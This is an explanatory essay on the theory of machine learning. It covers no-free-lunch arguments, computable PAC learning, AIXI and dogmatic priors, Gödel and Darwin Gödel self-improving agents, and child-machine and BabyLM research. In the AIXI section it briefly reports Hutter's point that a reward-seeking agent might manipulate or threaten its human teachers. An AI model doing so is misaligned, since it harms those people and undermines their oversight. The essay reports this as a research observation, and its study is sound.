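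Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data have simple structure, but ask which language makes them simple and why the next data set should be like the earlier ones. The learning-to-learn version of the theorem applies to any answer based on past success. Wolpert similarly objects that an earlier attempt to refute him with algorithmic information theory simply assumed a particular distribution of targets. Neither objection casts doubt on the measurements, which are good evidence that the average over all targets is a poor guide to how learners perform on the kinds of data people have gathered so far. But only someone who already accepts learning from experience can use these measurements to predict the future.

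Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning methods need two inputs, the data and a model, which is a class of hypotheses that somebody has chosen. They argue that such a method can be justified relative to its model, rather than by showing that the world suits learning. For example, picking the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample comes close to the best in any class of finite VC dimension, while picking the one with the most errors does not.

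They defend cross-validation in the same way. If two candidate methods produce rules with true error rates of 10 and 40 per cent, a test on 1,000 fresh examples will almost certainly identify the better rule, and anti-cross-validation will choose the worse one. The two procedures tie in Wolpert's average because, for nearly all the targets in it, both rules are wrong about half the time on unseen inputs.

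*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) builds on this account and adds that no model has an absolute justification, meaning one that holds in every situation. The PAC theorems do not provide one. A designer can use them to determine how to use a class of hypotheses and how much data it needs, but not which class to start with.

### Learners that a computer can run

The fundamental theorem of PAC learning allows the learner to be any mathematical function, including one that no program can compute. In 2020 Sushant Agarwal, Shai Ben-David and colleagues required the learner to be a program that always finishes, and found classes of VC dimension 1 that no such program can learn.

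One of these classes has a hypothesis hᵢ for each program i. hᵢ outputs yes on the input 2i, and also on 2i + 1 if program i finishes when given its own number. It outputs no on every other input. Each hypothesis outputs yes on at most two inputs, so each is easy to compute on its own. Suppose every example is the input 2i with the label yes. Only hᵢ fits these examples, so a learner that must choose from the class has to output it. Running hᵢ on 2i + 1 then shows whether program i finishes, so the learner could be used to solve the halting problem.

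The difficulty disappears if the learner may output a hypothesis from outside the class. It can then use the class of all functions that output yes on at most two inputs, which is easy to list and has VC dimension 2. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that this kind of remedy doesn't always work, and Sterkenburg proved this. In his proof, hypothesis hₛ outputs yes on x if program x finishes within s steps when given its own number. A program can list these hypotheses. Raising s can only change a no to a yes, so the VC dimension is again 1.

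Suppose a computable learner could learn this class, whether or not its hypotheses all belong to the class. Then, for any large enough n, the no-free-lunch argument gives a way to compute, from any n programs, a pattern of yeses and noes that no hypothesis hₛ produces on them. A standard theorem lets us write n programs that can each use the numbers of all n. Each program computes the forbidden pattern for the group, looks up its own entry, and halts if the entry is yes or runs forever if it is no. For large enough s, hₛ then produces exactly the forbidden pattern, which is a contradiction, so no such learner exists.

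Sterkenburg also showed that the old theorem nearly holds if the sample size must be computable too and the learner must choose from the class. Learning is then possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite and a program can find a hypothesis with the fewest errors on any sample. He left open whether requiring a computable sample size matters. Valentino Delle Rose and colleagues showed in 2023 that it does, because some classes have a computable learner but the number of examples it needs grows faster than any computable function. They also proved that, if the learner may go outside the class, a computable one exists exactly when a program can find a forbidden pattern for every group of some fixed size.

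### Can a program tell whether a class is learnable?

No program can decide, for every class of functions that a program can list, whether the class is PAC learnable. Given any program P, we can build a class by going through a list of all functions that answer yes to only finitely many inputs, adding the next function each time P completes a step. If P finishes, the class is finite and therefore learnable. If P runs forever, the class contains the whole list and has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable. A program that could decide learnability would therefore solve the halting problem.

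Matthias Caro published constructions of this kind in 2021, and Sterkenburg generalised the result to other definitions of learnability. Sterkenburg also cites a proof that the question is harder than the halting problem. It isn't limit-computable, so any program that keeps revising its guess will, for some classes, never settle on the right answer.

Caro also described, for any sufficiently powerful formal system, a class that is learnable if and only if the system is consistent. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the class is learnable either. It is still often easy to work out the VC dimension of a class that people have designed themselves, as it was for the threshold rules.

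### A learning problem and the continuum hypothesis

In 2019 Ben-David and four colleagues described a learning problem that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle. An unknown source produces numbers, and only finitely many numbers can appear. After seeing a sample, the learner must name a finite set that will contain the next number with high probability.

The problem is easy for whole numbers. The learner lists every number from 0 up to the largest one in the sample. After 99 examples, the chance that the next number is larger than all of them is at most 1 in 100. This method fails for real numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number.

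Whether another method exists depends on how many real numbers there are. Mathematicians write the infinite sizes in order as ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the set of real numbers has size ℵ₁. Gödel showed that the standard axioms can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen later showed that they can't prove it. According to *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019), the learning problem has a solution exactly when the size of the set of real numbers is ℵₖ for some whole number k. So there is a solution if the continuum hypothesis is true, but the axioms also allow the set of real numbers to be larger than every such ℵₖ, in which case there is no solution.

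The problem has a solution exactly when a kind of compression is possible. For some m, there must be a rule that drops one number from any set of m + 1 numbers and then, using only the m that are left, produces a finite list that includes the missing one. For whole numbers, m = 1 is enough, because the rule can keep the larger of two numbers and list every whole number up to it. For real numbers, the continuum hypothesis implies that such a rule exists with m = 2, but the proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain selections exist without giving any way to make them.

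Hart proves that no such rule is Borel measurable, a condition that practically every explicitly definable function meets. He concludes that "there is no algorithm that works", whatever the size of the set of real numbers. A second reason the result matters little for practical learners is that a computer stores each number as a finite string of bits. Finite strings can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the easy method for whole numbers solves the problem.

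## Does a universal learner still work when it must act for rewards?

A universal learner that acts for rewards loses the guarantee it has as a predictor, because its own choices determine what it sees. A predictor that makes a mistake still finds out what the next bit was. Turing's child machine was to act and receive rewards and punishments, so it would see the results of its own actions but not what other actions would have led to. So a badly chosen universal machine can make the standard theoretical agent follow almost any fixed habit, as long as the habit earns a little reward.

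### Solomonoff's mixture with actions

Hutter proposed this agent, called AIXI, in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, made up of an observation and a reward rₖ. The agent tries to collect as much total reward as possible by cycle m, its last.

An environment is a program that reads actions and prints percepts. AIXI doesn't know which program it is dealing with, so it uses Solomonoff's mixture with one change. The mixture ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) is now the total weight of the programs that would print these percepts if they were given these actions, and a program of l bits still has weight 2⁻ˡ. Hutter writes the agent's choice in one line:

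aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The last factor is the weight of everything seen so far together with one possible future. The bracket is the reward the agent would still collect in that future. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts, which the agent can't choose, and each max picks the best action given what has happened by then. The argmax at the front selects the action that starts the best plan.

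Suppose that an agent has only ever pressed button A, which pays 0.6 each time. Of the programs that fit this history, a quarter by weight make button B pay 1 every time, and the rest make it pay nothing. With one cycle left, A is worth 0.6 and B only 0.25. With n cycles left, the agent could try B once and then stay with the better button, which is worth

n/4 + ¾ × 0.6(n − 1).

This is more than 0.6n if n is at least 5. AIXI therefore explores without special instructions, but only when exploring has a higher expected reward under its mixture.

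### A score for every agent

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. An environment of complexity 10 can add at most 1/1,024 to the score.

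IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations would do better. But this learner would fail in an environment that rewards switching between two actions, because its table doesn't include its own last action. Adding that action to the table raises the learner's score. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to approximate them for a practical test.

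The weights favour agents that use Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter accept that this will sometimes get an agent killed. In their example, a questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or No?". Everyone who says yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

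### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and action 1 leads to a reward of 0 in every later cycle. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it will get no later reward in one of the two environments. No agent can therefore come close to the best possible reward in every computable environment, even with unlimited computing power.

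Real agents face milder versions of this. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stop for good before it has had a chance to learn about recharging. Hutter concluded that such a robot can't start without prior knowledge.

Even when no mistake is fatal, learning by acting can be very slow. Suppose exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible 20-bit actions earns a reward. An agent may have to try more than a million of them, although 20 bits are enough to specify the right one. A predictor would make only about 20 mistakes on a source this simple, because it sees the correct bit after each prediction. The agent learns from each failure only that one action was wrong, which is an extreme case of Turing's limit on what rewards can teach.

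Hutter proved a positive result for restricted classes of environments. If some policy (a rule for choosing actions) approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of the class, then so does an agent that uses a mixture over that class. One such class consists of environments with a limited number of situations, where the agent can always return to any situation it has left. The theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy achieves this in all of them.

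Hutter noted that when human teachers give the rewards, a sufficiently intelligent agent might earn more by manipulating or threatening them than by doing what they want. He thought any intelligence superior to ours could do this, so he did not regard it as a problem specific to AIXI.

### A threat that the agent never tests

For a predictor, a poor choice of universal machine costs a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such limit for AIXI. Take any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent does what π would do, but pays nothing ever again after the first deviation. Then define a new mixture,

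ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This mixture gives some weight to every environment that ξ includes, so it is universal too. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows π, the two parts of ξ′ predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, ν keeps about 99 per cent of the weight. On a scale where 1 means the maximum reward in every cycle, the expected reward for deviating is at most 0.0099, because the agent is 99 per cent sure that it would get nothing. It will therefore stick to π whenever it expects π to yield more than 0.01. For example, if following π means pressing a button that gives a reward of 0.02, the agent will never learn that the button beside it gives a reward of 1.

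As a predictor, ξ′ is hardly worse than ξ. Its total loss is at most about 7.6 bits higher on any data, and less than one bit higher while the agent obeys. The gruesome machine V's odd prediction lasted only until the data contradicted it. But AIXI's false belief is about what would happen if AIXI disobeyed, so the data can't contradict it while AIXI keeps obeying. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI will do the same, which is worse than random guessing.

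The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary machine, and for some universal machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. The examiner can also rig the test against AIXI by giving 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment that punishes an agent forever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and rewards it for any other first action.

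An older argument for AIXI was that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. If a rival acts differently from a policy π at some point, π does better than the rival in an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after π's action at that point and 0 forever after any other action.

Requiring that a machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs does little to exclude bad machines. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to simulate the dogmatic one, its program mainly has to describe π, which takes very few bits if π is "do nothing".

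The theorem shows that dogmatic machines exist, but it doesn't show that an ordinary programming language is one. Even with a better machine, though, an agent still relies on its initial weights for everything it has never tried. More exploration reduces this dependence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends, for example, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were real. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best still available to it, whichever universal machine it uses. They doubt that this is a good standard. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, where nothing better is available, and Lattimore's agent has to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

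### Futures that end and worlds with other agents

Some programs in the mixture stall, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter suggest that the missing probability could be the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a future that ends counts the same as one with no reward. If we subtracted 1 from every reward, ending would become the best outcome, even though the ranking of percepts would stay the same. How the agent values its own end therefore depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale.

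The guarantees for AIXI's mixture would not apply if AIXI met another AIXI. They require the true environment to be in the mixture, which includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can do this for AIXI's own choices, so the mixture leaves out an environment that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory for several agents that learn together.

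### How far AIXI is from a program

Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable, so a program can approach them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that for some universal machines, AIXI with an endless future is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may be equally good. A program that keeps improving its estimates can't distinguish a tie from a tiny difference, so it may switch between them forever. The other reason is that Hutter's definition includes only futures in which the percepts never stop, and no program can determine, even in the limit, which programs print forever.

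An agent is limit-computable if it accepts any action within ε of the best and works out values one step at a time. If the environment is computable and the agent knows which environment it is in, a computer can find a nearly optimal action.

Hutter's AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It competes only with programs that are at most l bits long and take at most time t per cycle. Each program must output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. AIXItl first checks every proof up to some length and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs them all and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. No program within the limits that has such a proof gives a higher estimate.

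AIXItl takes time of the order of 2ˡ × t per cycle, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time allowed for each program. For 40-bit programs that need a millisecond each, one action takes about 35 years, as in Levin search. Before its first action, AIXItl must also check proofs, and checking all those of 1,000 bits takes around 10³⁰⁷ steps. It may also pass over a program that acts well because it finds no proof that the program does so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a universal machine with which AIXItl never acts.

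### Proving that a change will help

AIXItl chooses among programs but doesn't alter itself. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the machine searches for a proof that a rewrite would increase its expected reward, and makes the change only when it finds one. The proof search is part of the code, so a rewrite can also speed up the search for later improvements.

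A proof of this kind relies on the machine's assumptions about its environment without testing them. If the machine starts with a dogmatic prior, it can correctly prove from that prior that disobedience won't increase its expected reward.

The more immediate difficulty is that useful proofs are very hard to find. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues think that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests may help a coding program built on one language model and hinder a program built on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested changes by experiment instead of requiring proof.

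### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, made of Python code and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, but the language model never changes. The new agent then takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

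The tests were SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, whole benchmark | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Best SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
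| Best Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Best SWE-bench agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |

The second and third rows show why a proof is worth more than a test score. When a search keeps the best of many agents, some of the winner's score comes from luck or a good fit to those particular tasks. The gain fell from 24 percentage points to 16.5 on the whole of Polyglot, but some of it carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The new features included editing parts of a file instead of replacing it, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

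Two comparisons suggest that both self-modification and the archive helped. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When each agent could build only on the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Some ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a machine that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

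Later systems have scored higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, judges an agent by how well its descendants do. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it solved 56.7 per cent of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a newer system that solved 78.3 per cent of the same tasks. These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the progress came from better self-improvement.

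The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself by changing its own code, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help it improve itself in this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore made the procedure for proposing changes editable as well. Over five runs, their system's median accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 71 per cent. Part of that gain was only learning how to reply, because the first answers scored 0 for being in the wrong format. An existing hand-built system scored 63 per cent, within the new system's margin of error.

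A better test is whether the system had learned to improve agents in general. Zhang and colleagues took agents from runs on paper reviewing and robot training, and had them develop a grader for mathematics olympiad solutions. These agents produced much better graders than the original agent could, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. In these experiments, people still fixed the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to develop further. The researchers write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

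## How much must a child machine have built in?

Turing guessed that a child's mind would be simple enough to program easily, and that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. The first guess looks reasonable today, because the code that defines and trains a small language model can fit in a few hundred lines, not counting standard libraries. But nobody has yet built a machine for which both guesses are true. Large language models are trained on hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a young child hears, and models trained on only as many words as a child hears fall short of adults in grammar.

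Every learner has some bias, so no child machine can be blank. The dispute is over whether to build in knowledge of the world or only a general way of learning. Turing remarked that, for his purposes, mechanism and writing were "almost synonymous". A designer could therefore build in from the start anything a teacher could later write in the child's notebook.

### Readings of Turing's proposal

Proudfoot (2017) stresses that Turing aimed to follow human development. On this reading, training the machine to obey commands is only the first step, because it must also learn initiative.

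Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, finds three plans in Turing's 1950 paper: programming the adult mind by hand, letting a simple machine learn from rewards and punishments, and starting a learner with logic and background knowledge. The third is close to Muggleton's field, inductive logic programming. A program in this field might start with the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's parent. Given the further fact that Ann is Cara's grandparent, it can propose the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Without the idea of a parent, the program would have to learn much more from the same example.

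Freer and colleagues represent a learner's starting knowledge as a program that generates possibilities at random. A second program rejects those that don't fit the evidence. If the first program picks whole numbers from 1 to 180 and the evidence is that the number is divisible by 2, 3 and 5, six possibilities remain. If it picks only from 1 to 50, the number 30 is the only one left. A learner with the smaller range gets more from the same evidence, but it can never find the right answer if the number is 120.

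Turing left the starting point open. He suggested either beginning with an abstract activity such as chess, or giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing things out and naming them. He thought people should try both.

### McCarthy's and Minsky's replies

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that evolution had built in much of what a child would otherwise have to learn. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) argued that the world has a structure of its own and that brains have evolved to recognise it. For example, objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them, and they usually move from one place to another through the points in between. A child who expects this can learn which objects there are without first having to discover, from shifting patches of colour, that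 there are objects at all.

In later slides, McCarthy called the alternative a "Lockean" baby, after the philosopher John Locke, and bet that such a baby would take a long time to infer three-dimensional objects. He didn't want to copy real children exactly, since a designer might sometimes do better. He noted that evolution elaborated on abilities that animals already had rather than designing humans from scratch.

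The drawback of McCarthy's approach is that someone must work out the innate knowledge and write it down, which is the kind of labour Turing hoped to avoid. Muggleton groups McCarthy's early work on common sense with programming by hand, because it used logic but no learning.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that several attempts at baby machines had made progress at first and then stopped. He suspected that the machines had failed to develop good new ways of representing knowledge. He also thought that the better a system works, the more likely any change is to make it worse.

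Turing had described this kind of stalling by comparing ideas with neutrons in a nuclear reactor. If each idea in a mind leads to 0.9 further ideas on average, one idea from a teacher produces ten, including itself, and then the chain ends. If each leads to more than one, the chain can continue indefinitely. Turing called such a mind supercritical and asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. Minsky's observation suggests that the early baby machines were not, but it doesn't show which built-in structure would have kept them from stalling.

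### What infants know about objects

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists can test what infants expect. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. After the block was removed, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had expected a single rod. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman found that five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a hidden box than when it stopped at the box. Spelke concluded that infants have innate "core knowledge" of objects as things that hold together and persist.

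Susan Carey accepts core knowledge but has helped show its limits. In an experiment she ran with Fei Xu, infants saw a toy duck and a ball come out from behind a screen, one at a time. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if the screen then dropped to reveal only one toy, but ten-month-olds did not. Carey argues that children construct concepts that core knowledge doesn't contain, such as the whole numbers.

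The main objection is that a four-month-old has already spent more than a thousand hours awake. Newborns in a similar rod experiment seemed to see two separate pieces, so the ability to see a partly hidden rod as one object may come from early learning or from later growth of the brain. Chicks provide clearer evidence of innate knowledge. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a single cardboard triangle, and within days the chicks treated a partly covered triangle as a whole one. Evolution can therefore build in such knowledge, though this doesn't prove that it did so in humans.

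A recent experiment counts against McCarthy's bet. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues trained networks to predict missing parts of videos, without building in any notion of an object. The networks could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones better than chance, even when trained on only a week of unique footage. A designer still chose what the networks had to predict, but it seems a machine can learn something about how objects persist fairly quickly.

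### The case for building in little

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but as computers get faster, general methods based on search and learning overtake those programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that designers should build in only methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

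Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied that learning systems still relied on human design. People built the networks that transformed computer vision to apply the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, so the networks needn't learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sutton's examples also come from fields where computing power, and often data, kept growing. A Go program can play itself millions of times, but a machine that must learn from the amount of speech heard in one childhood can't make up for poor built-in assumptions with more data.

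Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" applies a similar argument to people. Cannell sees the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a general learning system. In his view, evolution supplied its initial layout, its way of learning and its goals, and experience supplies most of the rest. "Universal" here means able to acquire a very wide range of skills, which is much weaker than being able to learn every computable sequence.

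Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and the animals could use the area to see. However, the cells were less neatly arranged than in a normal visual area, and the ferrets saw less sharply. The experiments show that one part of the cortex can take over another's function. They don't show that the cortex starts with few assumptions, because sight and hearing may rely on the same ones, such as that neighbouring signals tend to be related.

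The size of the genome also limits what can be innate. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most six billion bits. The cortex has more than 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each one separately. But six billion bits is six times the storage Turing thought a machine would need to play the imitation game, so there is room for a great deal of inborn knowledge.

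An innate mechanism may also be more general than the ability it produces. Seymour Papert made this point against the philosopher Jerry Fodor and against Chomsky, who holds that children are born with knowledge specific to language. The Daily Papert's *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* describes his example, a perceptron, which is a simple network that adds up evidence from many small detectors. It learned to count irregular shapes by using the theorem that the turns around the edge of any shape without holes add up to 360 degrees. An L-shape has five outward corners and one inward corner, so its turns add up to 5 × 90 − 90 = 360 degrees. Adding up all the turns in a picture and dividing by 360 gives the number of shapes. Nobody had built this rule into the perceptron. The example shows that an impressive skill doesn't need its own mechanism, but it doesn't show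 that language is such a skill.

### How many words does it take?

By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process sentences much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is 27 trillion words, or 540,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

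Turing's guess was about how much work it would take to educate the machine, and nobody had to write those trillions of words specially for it. Still, the comparison shows that these models need far more language than a child does.

Comparing only the number of words that children and language models learn from leaves out everything the child sees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that by age four, a child's brain has received about as many bytes through the eyes as there are in the text used to train a large model. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are born blind also learn to speak well, so sight alone can't explain why children need fewer words than models do.

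### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests what models can learn from about as much language as a child gets. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the 2026 round. Entrants in the "strict" track may use up to 100 million words, and those in the "strict-small" track up to 10 million. A new track allows 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese combined.

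Models may go through their text about ten times, so the limits on total training text, counting repeats, are a billion words and 100 million words. The organisers introduced these limits in 2025 after finding that entrants with more computing power could gain an advantage by repeating the text many more times. They point out that children don't hear everything hundreds of times.

The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual adults agree with the expected answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, and a group's majority view matches them 96 per cent of the time. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best BabyLM model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. It won in 2024,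 when entrants could still train on the same text as many times as they liked.

Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give scores for the current strict track. Their best model ranked sixth of 55 when they wrote. These are some of its results, with those of the organisers' basic model, GPT-2:

| Test | Task | Guessing | GPT-2 | Brasoveanu and colleagues |
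|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| EWoK | Use basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Entity tracking | Pick out what is in a box after several moves | 20 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| Average of all nine measures | | | 40.7 | 43.9 |

The chance score of 20 on entity tracking assumes five possible answers, which is how *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. McCarthy wanted to build in the ability to keep track of objects, and these two models do no better at it than chance. Models like these may be able to learn it, though, since one of Brasoveanu and colleagues' other models scored 33.6 when they retrained it from a different random start.

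Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that the highest average in the strict-small track on 8 September 2026 was 42.25. Their automated research system developed the winning model. The average combines very different measures, including how well a model predicts people's reading times, so it isn't the percentage of English a model has mastered.

Some of this year's gains depend on help from larger models. *Qwenfant* (2026), which led the multilingual track when its developers submitted it, scored 11 points above the baseline. It learned from text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Although Qwenfant was trained on about as many words as a child encounters, the larger model had been trained on far more.

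### Does the gap show that grammar is innate?

Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear fit many different grammars, yet children all settle on the same complex rules. For example, to turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front. But that rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Chomsky concluded that children must have inborn constraints specific to language.

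Bazin and colleagues find that small language models do badly on such cases. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not learn to follow the main-clause rule. On a newer test of the constructions in this debate, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words, and it hardly beat chance on forming questions even with more text. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't refute Chomsky, but don't prove him right either, because other general learners might succeed where today's networks fail.

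The comparison with children is also rough. Less than a third of the official 100-million-word corpus is speech to or by children, and the rest includes film subtitles, stories and a simplified Wikipedia. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations had the same BLiMP scores as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, so the source of the text seems to matter little. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children either have different biases from these models or use something that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking.

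Brasoveanu and colleagues tested whether a modest built-in bias would help a language model. Seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in the pattern ABA can recognise it in new syllables, which suggests that they can separate the pattern from the syllables that form it. An ordinary language model gathers information about earlier words mainly by passing along their features. The researchers added components that pass along how two words are related, using an abstract label in place of the words' features. Trained on 10 million words, their best model with these components scored 70.7 on BLiMP, against 68.2 for the best ordinary model. The two models also differed in other details, so the new components may not account for the whole gain.

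GPT-BERT scored five points higher with ten times as much text. The gain of 2.5 points is therefore similar to what two or three times as much text might bring, though the models are too different for an exact comparison. Devoting more of the network to relations brought no further gains.

### Does a child machine need company?

Turing wrote in 1948 that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power", and that people absorb the techniques of others during their first twenty years. This idea is central to Sterrett's reading of Turing. Edmonds and Gershenson go further, arguing that a machine could pass a long version of the imitation game only after growing up in a human culture for a considerable time. They rely on the hypothesis that human brains evolved mainly for living in groups, with puzzle-solving as a by-product. On this view, a designer couldn't finish building an intelligence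 and then add social knowledge to it.

They also try to prove that some things can be learned but not designed. Their example is a table showing which of the first n programs finish on which of the first n inputs. The table is limit-computable, since a learner can start with "no" everywhere and change an entry to "yes" when that program finishes on that input. But no program can produce the correct table for every n and stop, because that would solve the halting problem.

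This proof doesn't support the claim that a learning machine needs an upbringing. The learner is an ordinary program that somebody designed, and it works alone. It succeeds only because it never has to signal that it has finished.

Their argument from culture is stronger, but a machine may be able to learn much of that culture by reading. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of five-minute imitation games when it was told to play a character. Edmonds and Gershenson have in mind a much longer test, in which the machine must keep learning from the conversation. They compare a machine that has stopped learning to a person who can't form new memories and may seem normal at first, but not for long.

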